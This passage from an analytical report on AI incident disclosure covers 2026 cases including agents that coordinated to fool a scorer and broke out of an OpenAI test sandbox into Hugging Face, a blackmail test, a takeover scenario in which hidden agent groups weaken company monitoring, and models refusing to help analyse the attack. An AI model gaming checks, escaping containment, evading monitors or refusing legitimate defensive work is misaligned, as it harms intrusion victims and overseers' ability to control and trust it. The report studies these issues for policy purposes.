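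But the publicity reading doesn't fit well with the way many of the 2026 disclosures came out. OpenAI confirmed the German wiki episode only after press reports, and Google did the same with its model's intrusions. Australia heard about the Medicare intrusion 84 days after it happened. A company trying to advertise its models' powers would have announced these incidents itself. Two days after OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, its president, Greg Brockman, dodged journalists' questions about it, according to Fortune (2026).

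OpenAI also doesn't fit the theory that companies want strict rules. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) quotes Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, as saying that the legislature's version would have required OpenAI to disclose the attack, and that the weaker final version followed lobbying by OpenAI and others. A milder version of the theory fits better, since a company could want uniform national rules without wanting strict ones. According to Common Dreams, Ricky Ho, an investment fund manager, told readers that OpenAI was effectively arguing for one national strategy to replace a patchwork of state laws and export controls.

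The publicity reading also explains how companies word their disclosures better than it explains why they disclose. OpenAI had little choice but to admit the Hugging Face attack, but it chose to say that the incident involved "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities". The phrase makes the model sound impressive and makes the company's failure to contain it seem more excusable.

### A sign of growing danger

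Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, drew one of the most alarming conclusions from it. Six months earlier, the typical known case of cheating involved a single agent editing a test or looking up an answer. In July, more than 1,000 agents worked together on ways to fool a scorer, and some urged others to "accept permadeath" to get information for the group, as The Indian Express reports.

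Speaking for herself, Cotra felt that the attack was more than halfway from the earlier cheating to a full AI takeover. After another jump of that size, she thinks, agents might try hard to keep a hidden group of agents running inside an AI company. This group could weaken the company's monitoring and recruit newer models while the company handed more of its work to AI. By the time governments and armies also depended on these systems, the group might be able to seize power. Cotra estimated that agents would probably be able to set up the hidden group within six months, which some readers mistook for a prediction of a takeover in that time.

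According to Fortune (2026), Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, said that people had long expected such an incident and that the best scientists and engineers still don't know how to prevent it.

People who read the disclosures this way tend to assume companies understate the danger, since a developer has little to gain from making its own agents look treacherous. Cotra worries that companies could cover up later cases and that the public may not get another warning this clear.

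The Hugging Face attack is stronger evidence than the blackmail test, because nobody staged it and the victim was real. But in both cases the models had a goal and, often, no permitted way to reach it, so both are mainly evidence of how models behave in that situation. This isn't very reassuring, because people will sometimes give agents impossible tasks by mistake.

The missing base rates are a bigger problem for this reading. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI bot's rogue attack rattles industry leaders, policymakers and consumers* (2026) cites METR's 44 incidents but not the number of runs, and METR's catalog couldn't supply a meaningful one. Cotra's "more than halfway" is also hard to defend, because nobody knows how to measure the distance between cheating on a test and taking over a company, and she is projecting a trend from two points.

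Still, rare misbehavior can be dangerous. At a company that runs millions of tasks, even a low rate can produce many attempts, and a group of agents might need only one to succeed.

### Companies that monitor themselves

Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, credited OpenAI with improving its security after the attack, but said that "their own report makes the case against self-monitoring better than we ever could", according to The Western Journal's *Tech Giant Details How Its AI Went Haywire*. He wants enforceable safeguards instead of voluntary promises.

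Steinhauser's argument assumes only that people under pressure to launch products find reasons to carry on, not that OpenAI is dishonest. OpenAI's staff did let the test continue after the June 27 alert. An anonymous OpenAI employee also told Booth that the company carefully monitors agents on its coding platform, Codex, but runs models under evaluation on a separate system that it doesn't monitor by default. OpenAI was therefore monitoring agents it had told to hack less closely than agents writing its software.

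However, the companies themselves found much of the evidence against self-monitoring. Anthropic found its models' break-ins in its own logs, and the public knows about the June 27 alert because OpenAI disclosed it. Outsiders also wouldn't necessarily run risky tests any better, as AISI's own incident showed.

Steinhauser's argument is stronger on who decides how to respond to a warning than on who detects it. OpenAI had already found the message board by June 27, so better detection would not have helped that day. Someone with the authority to stop the test and no stake in its results might have helped.

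### Ordinary security failures

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, thinks the language of "rogue" AI is a problem. She wrote that it "leads to groupthink" among people who can't tell autonomy from a badly designed reward on a task the AI was told to do. Some ethicists also worry that companies will blame their algorithms to avoid responsibility, according to the Los Angeles Times.

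Khlaaf once worked on safety systems at OpenAI as a contractor and has audited systems of the kind used in nuclear power plants. She told Booth that sandboxes, the software enclosures meant to contain a model during a test, are "notoriously insecure". OpenAI's was connected to a service for downloading software, so it wasn't fully sealed. Nuclear plants often physically disconnect important systems from the internet. Khlaaf also rejects the argument that trade secrets make outside inspection impossible, because inspectors get access to nuclear and aircraft systems whose makers have secrets too.

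Khlaaf assumes that AI companies care more about speed than about precautions that are normal in other industries. The connected service and the lack of default monitoring both support this assumption, and neither requires a theory about what the agents wanted.

But the agents broke out through a previously unknown flaw, and few security standards are designed to stop 1,200 cooperating intruders. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, wants stronger containment but told Booth that the world should prepare for a time when "even best practices aren't really good enough". Disconnecting a system is also impractical when its task requires the internet, as in the test that produced Claude's false police tip.

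Khlaaf's and Cotra's views are more compatible than their language suggests. Engineers disconnect parts of a nuclear plant because an accident there could be terrible. Someone who wants AI companies to meet the same standard has to believe that AI failures could be serious, even if they don't believe that AI is about to take over.

### Disclosure as responsible practice

The companies present their disclosures as a service to others. Anthropic said it published the espionage report to help industry, governments and researchers strengthen their defenses. OpenAI said letting in the Hugging Face investigators "sets an important precedent for the industry", according to The Indian Express. On July 24, OpenAI had promised a technical report "for everyone" without giving a date. The report came out 33 days later.

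Anthropic's fourth break-in is probably the best evidence for this reading. The company disclosed it even though no outsider had reported it and it exposed a gap in Anthropic's first search. The German wiki episode, which OpenAI withheld without a good security reason, is the hardest case to explain.

David Krueger, who founded the advocacy group Evitable, said of the Hugging Face disclosure, "Let's not celebrate them for telling us about it", and added that he would celebrate when OpenAI stopped putting his life at risk. Disclosing an attack doesn't make up for it, but if critics treat a company that discloses an incident the same as one that hides it, they give the next company less reason to be open.

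### What would count against each reading

| Reading | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Growing danger | More capable models misbehave less often on impossible tasks, over a published number of runs, and outside testers get the same result |
| Failed self-monitoring | Outsiders search a developer's full logs and find nothing serious that the company missed or left out |
| Ordinary security failures | Agents escape from a test that met the standards of the nuclear or aircraft industry |
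| Publicity or favorable rules | Developers promptly publish incidents that make their models look weak or their staff careless, and support rules that burden them more than small competitors |
| Responsible practice | Court records or leaks reveal serious incidents that a company knew about and had no security reason to withhold |

Evidence on the last of these readings may arrive first. California's lawsuit could force OpenAI to describe the more than 80 cases in which it allegedly lost control of its agents. If most were trivial, leaving them out of its public reports would look more reasonable.

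More than one reading can be right. Anthropic may have had different motives for its espionage report than OpenAI had for its technical report, and a company may disclose an incident responsibly but describe it in terms that flatter itself.

### Shared facts and different policies

The camps disagree less about what happened at Hugging Face than about what to do next. Khlaaf stresses that the agents were working on a task OpenAI had given them. Wildeford, who worries much more about losing control of AI, said the attack "happened because the model wanted to do well on an exam". Khlaaf wants companies to improve their security and put more resources into abilities that help defenders, while Wildeford wants the government to be able to see what the companies are building.

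Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wants to require companies to report incidents. He believes the attack was unprecedented but said he couldn't be sure because such reports are voluntary. Lawmakers could adopt all of these proposals together.

Hugging Face drew a different lesson. Leading American models refused to help it analyze the attack because of their safeguards, so it used a Chinese model. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that safety requires "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". This is a serious practical point, but it also suits the business interests of a company that hosts open models. Broad access conflicts with the policies that Cotra's argument seems to support, because nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded it.

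The espionage report is different because critics dispute the facts as well. Publishing more of the technical evidence could have settled some of the factual dispute, but probably not the dispute between Murphy and LeCun over open models.

### What the polls measure

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 American adults that ended on September 20, 2026, 73% worried that AI companies weren't doing enough to prevent serious harm. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development and 13% thought it would be bad. A CBS News poll published two days earlier found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

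In October, an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll found that 73% of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

None of these results measures how people reacted to a particular disclosure. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, the share of people who said AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September. If the August poll was about as large as September's, chance could account for a change of up to nearly four points. Even if the rise was real, OpenAI's six incident reports, a public resignation at Anthropic and calls by AI companies for a slowdown all came within a few weeks, so the poll can't separate their effects.

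The wording of a question can also change poll results more than a month of news does. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 11% of people called AI a positive thing, and half were unsure or didn't answer. In the ABC poll, 42% said AI was good for society, and nearly everyone took a position.

Pollsters could measure reactions to a disclosure by randomly showing some people a summary of the incident, others the company's own statement and the rest neither, then comparing their answers. They could also ask beforehand how much each person trusted the company. The results would show whether people who distrust a developer respond to its admissions as LeCun responded to Anthropic's report, or whether most of the public is easier to persuade.

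## How disclosure practices are graded

Few of the people in those polls will have read a system card or a safety framework. Several research groups score these documents, and journalists, investors and officials can use the scores without reading the originals. Companies know this, so the scoring rules affect what they publish.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scores 13 companies on what they disclose about building, testing and selling their main models. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies on their safety practices as well as their openness. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), from the nonprofit SaferAI, grades 12 companies on their safety frameworks alone. *The 2025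 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 widely used AI agents but doesn't rank them.

| | Who chose the indicators | Can companies answer? | Final result | What earns credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | The researchers, with outside review | Yes, before and after scoring | Points out of 100 | Specific, useful information |
| Future of Life Institute | The institute | Yes, through a survey | Letter grade | Good practice, as far as reviewers can see it |
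| Stelling and colleagues | The researchers, from risk management in other industries | They describe no such stage | Percentage | Firm, detailed commitments |
| *The 2025 AI Agent Index* | The researchers | Yes, by email | None | None |

### From indicators to a score

Wan and colleagues grade companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, and a company's score is the number it satisfies. Thirty-four indicators cover what goes into a model, such as training data and computing power, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover how people use it. Seven companies wrote reports on their own models. For the other six, the researchers searched public documents with help from an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude. Two researchers scored each indicator separately and agreed 89% of the time. Companies then had a week to respond, and their replies raised scores by almost ten points on average.

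The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Some companies did become less open. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs published how much computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it didn't. However, 55 of the 100 indicators were new and only nine were unchanged, and half as many companies wrote their own reports as in 2024. The two averages therefore don't show how much of the fall came from companies disclosing less.

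The Future of Life Institute chose 37 indicators in six domains and collected evidence up to June 3, 2026. It also sent a survey to the nine companies, and five answered. Answering is one of the indicators. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the domains they knew, weighing the indicators as they saw fit. The institute converted the letters to numbers, averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, and averaged the six domains. The four indicators on safety frameworks together therefore count as much as the ten on information sharing.

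Letter grades can make small differences look important. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C because it scored 2.28 and a C+ starts at 2.3. If one reviewer had graded it a full letter higher in one domain, it would probably have kept its C+. Google DeepMind also received a C, with a score of 2.01.

One indicator under information sharing records whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe. A company could publish everything it knows and still disagree with that policy.

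Stelling and colleagues use 65 criteria and score each from 0% to 100%. Two researchers did the first scoring and two others reviewed it. Phrases such as "we may consider" score lower than "we will". Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33% and G42, an Emirati company, with 24%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework.

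These scores can go out of date quickly. Anthropic's 34% is for a framework it replaced in February 2026. The Future of Life Institute reports that SaferAI has since updated its online ratings. The institute's own evidence ends more than a month before the Hugging Face break-in.

For the AI Agent Index, researchers tried to fill in 45 fields for each of 30 agents, or 1,350 in all, using public information and correspondence with developers. They found no public information for 198 of these fields, about 15%. This approach avoids having to weigh a privacy policy against a safety test, but leaves readers to judge which gaps matter.

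None of these projects can establish that what companies publish is true. Stelling and colleagues take frameworks at face value, and the Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has to assume official reports are truthful. Wan and colleagues have at least tried to stop rewarding uninformative statements. In earlier editions, a company could earn a point for a vague description of its model's abilities, such as "text generation". The company now has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have.

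### Anthropic in two indexes

Anthropic came first in the AI Safety Index. In the Transparency Index, it scored 46, less than half of IBM's 95.

Most of the 49-point gap between IBM and Anthropic comes from questions about how companies build their models, where IBM earned all 34 points and Anthropic earned at most three. The Future of Life Institute has no indicator for training data, computing power or energy use, but it gives credit for safety research and for monitoring models inside the company, which helps Anthropic.

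The two indexes also cover different companies. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs took the top three places in the transparency index, but the Future of Life Institute, which concentrates on companies with the most capable models, grades none of the three. Anthropic ranks highest in each index among the eight companies that both cover.

DeepSeek's position changes more. It ranks fourth of those eight for transparency, partly because it discloses details such as the hardware it used and how long training took. It ranks seventh for safety, with an F, because it has no published safety framework and did poorly in every domain.

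Even two gradings of safety can disagree. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one percentage point ahead of Google DeepMind, while the Future of Life Institute puts Google DeepMind well ahead. They explain that Meta's framework has more explicit commitments, whereas broader indexes also count research and model cards. The one-point lead also means little because Stelling and colleagues had to choose between scores such as 25% and 50% on each criterion.

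### Do candid developers pay for it?

Developers complain that they get worse headlines for admitting problems than rivals who say nothing. Anthropic is the obvious example, because most of the public incidents in METR's catalog came from Anthropic's own system cards.

A scorecard can also favor companies that hide incidents. This year the Future of Life Institute added an indicator for publicly reported safety incidents and how the company responded, but reviewers can't mark a company down for an incident it keeps hidden. Anthropic still got the highest grade in the domain that includes this indicator, a B-.

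A related problem is that companies that never promised to pause development can't be criticized for weakening that promise. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with the reviewers' criticism of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening theirs. These four companies also have the best overall grades.

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place, but revised its policy mainly because it feared falling behind if it slowed down alone. Even readers who find that argument reasonable are entitled to judge Anthropic for changing its promise, and doing so doesn't penalize the company for its candor.

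Finding a penalty for candor would require comparing two companies that did the same thing, one that admitted it and one that was caught. The penalty would be any extra harm suffered by the company that admitted it. Australia's prime minister and the Philadelphia police both complained about delays, so neither reaction suggests that prompt disclosure would have been punished.

The blackmail test comes closer to showing a developer penalized for candor. Claude's blackmail happened only in a fictional scenario, and it would not have made headlines if Anthropic hadn't reported it. When LeCun accused companies of frightening people with "dubious studies", he was objecting to their publishing the studies at all.

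Companies also seem to expect trouble if they disclose risks. Wan and colleagues found that 12 of 13 companies disclosed tests of what their models could do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at launch. The researchers suggest that reporting risks could expose companies to lawsuits, while reporting what their models can do helps sell them. Some of the other nine companies may not have run the tests.

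The scorecards, however, clearly favor openness. Three of the four companies that didn't answer the Future of Life Institute's survey received an F, and none of the five that answered did. One survey question can't explain so large a difference, but a company that wanted a good grade would have no reason to leave the survey unanswered. OpenAI's silence about the German wiki also brought it bad publicity once Reuters found out.

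This last kind of evidence is misleading, though, because it leaves out the incidents that companies successfully kept secret. Critics see only the failed attempts at secrecy, so secrecy looks riskier than it is.

The four developers that Irregular warned in July 2026 had similar problems and disclosed them at different times. Researchers could count the news stories about each company and check whether those that disclosed earlier got harsher coverage. The comparison would be rough, since four companies are too few for a firm conclusion and their incidents weren't equally serious.

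A company may have a good reason to stay silent about an incident even if nobody punishes candor. Suppose the incident itself will cost the company $10 million in fines and lost business, whether the company discloses it or someone else exposes it. If the company says nothing, there is a 20% chance of exposure, and the cover-up would then cost another $10 million. Silence therefore costs 0.2 × $20 million, or $4 million on average, which is $6 million less than disclosure.

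There are three ways to make honesty cheaper than silence in this example:

- Raise the chance of exposure above 50%.
- Raise the extra penalty for the cover-up above $40 million.
- Cut the cost to a company that comes forward below $4 million.

The Future of Life Institute wants its index to create "reputational pressure". This can help if the pressure falls on companies that refuse to answer. If it falls equally on every company that has a bad incident, companies have more to lose by disclosing one.

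### Safetywashing

Other critics worry that companies can do well on scorecards without making anything safer. They call this safetywashing, which means publishing safety material that improves a company's reputation but doesn't change how it builds or uses its models.

Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company could score 54%, three times the median, by adopting the best commitment any competitor has made on each criterion. They reasonably present this as evidence that companies could do much better, but a company could also get most of the way to that score by copying competitors' text. They acknowledge that they grade whether a commitment exists, not how good it is, so a company can earn credit for a danger threshold that is far too high. They also cite xAI, which promised in its framework to share test results and then released Grok 4 without a model card.

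*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face. Almost all of them (99.6%) had a model card, and 75% of the cards included content specifically about safety. But this content was often only a general warning, such as "may generate harmful content", with no information on how anyone had tested the model or when it failed.

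Chae and colleagues also found practically no relationship between a model's popularity and how much information its card contained about safety and permitted uses. Users apparently don't reward or punish developers for thorough documentation. But the researchers measured thoroughness partly by counting keywords, so a card full of empty warnings could score well in their study too.

Documents written for appearances can still be useful if someone can enforce them. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking its framework only because OpenAI had published one, and California can now fine companies for such violations. The risk of being accused or fined gives companies a reason to be vague, since it is hard to prove that a company broke a promise to "consider" something. Stelling and colleagues mark companies down for vague wording, so language that protects a company legally may lower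 its grade.

Some companies publish more because of scorecards. Wan and colleagues report that eight of 13 companies now describe how they protect their models from theft, some of them because of the index. An earlier study looked at 16 companies that had promised the US government they would take such measures, and found nothing public about them from 11. The index has improved the descriptions, but readers can't tell from it whether the models are any harder to steal.

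### Common templates and fixed dates

With a common template, every company has to answer the same questions, so readers notice when an answer is missing. An audit card is a proposed template for outside reviews in which the auditors state who they are, who paid them, what they examined and how, what access they had, how they protected their independence, and who can check their work. A company could still restrict its auditors, but it would be harder to present a brief review as a thorough investigation.

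Chae and colleagues propose a documentation template for models that anyone can download, covering which other models shaped each one and how it behaved in safety tests. Evidence from Hugging Face suggests that headings alone won't accomplish much. The site's standard template already had a risk section, but it was optional, and many developers left it out or filled it with generic warnings. A template works better when it requires something hard to fake. Wan and colleagues, for instance, count a test as reproducible only if the company releases the code and prompts, and the STREAM checklist lists similarly specific details to report about tests of chemical and biological abilities.

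Templates, like attestations, also make lying riskier. A company that writes "none" in a field for unauthorized access has made a statement that a court or journalist can prove false. In the example above, this raises the penalty for a cover-up.

A company that discloses an incident alone gets all the attention, as Anthropic did with its fourth break-in. If every developer had to publish a report on the same day each quarter, an admission would be one of several, and a missing report would be obvious. Companies also couldn't hold bad news for a busy news day. Urgent warnings to victims would have to go out separately, and faster than the deadlines OpenAI has set for its own reports.

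Regular reports could still make the companies that search hardest look worse, so each company would need to describe its search even when it found nothing. A report of no incidents would be reassuring if the company had searched 100 million transcripts, but not if it hadn't searched.

### Aviation's confidential reports

In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to an airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines.

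The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, began collecting reports of such near misses in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licenses. In 1976, NASA took over the collection as a neutral party that knew about aviation but had no power to punish anyone. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System still works much the same way.

A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or flight attendant who makes or sees a mistake sends NASA a description. Analysts read it and may call the person for more details. If the danger is urgent, they alert the FAA or others who can fix it. The analysts then remove names and other identifying details, and send the person a dated receipt. Many of the anonymous accounts go into a public database.

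The FAA can't use these reports to punish the people who file them, except in cases involving accidents or crimes. If it learns of a violation some other way, such as from a controller, it can still put the violation on the pilot's record. But it will waive the fine or suspension if the pilot filed a report within ten days, didn't break the rule on purpose, and had no other violation in the previous five years. The protection also doesn't cover pilots who turn out to be unqualified. Pilots therefore have a selfish reason to report quickly.

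The number of voluntary aviation reports doesn't measure the accident rate, because investigators learn of accidents through separate, compulsory reports. It doesn't measure the rate of near misses either, because it depends on how many people choose to report them, so it can rise while flying gets safer. An AI developer's incident count can likewise rise when its monitoring improves.

The reports aren't a representative sample either. A pilot who knows a controller noticed a mistake has more to gain from immunity than one whose mistake nobody saw, and several people may report the same event. The system is good for discovering that a chart is confusing, but investigators need other data to find out how often it confuses people.

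In an AI version, developers could send reports of near misses to a neutral body, which would look for shared problems like the one Irregular found and warn other developers. A company that reported promptly could receive a lower fine. California already keeps incident reports confidential, but SB 53 covers few near misses and doesn't guarantee lower fines for companies that come forward.

Confidentiality would be harder to maintain in AI than in aviation. Thousands of pilots might have made a given mistake, but only a few companies build the most advanced AI models, so rivals could probably tell which company a detailed account came from. Removing the identifying details might also remove what others could learn from the account.

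Immunity is riskier too, because the reporter would usually be a company that controls the evidence and has lawyers to decide what to file. It could report every embarrassing incident just to reduce its fines and keep the public from finding out. Immunity should therefore not cover deliberate violations, serious harm or late reports, and it shouldn't excuse a company from telling the people whose systems its agents entered.
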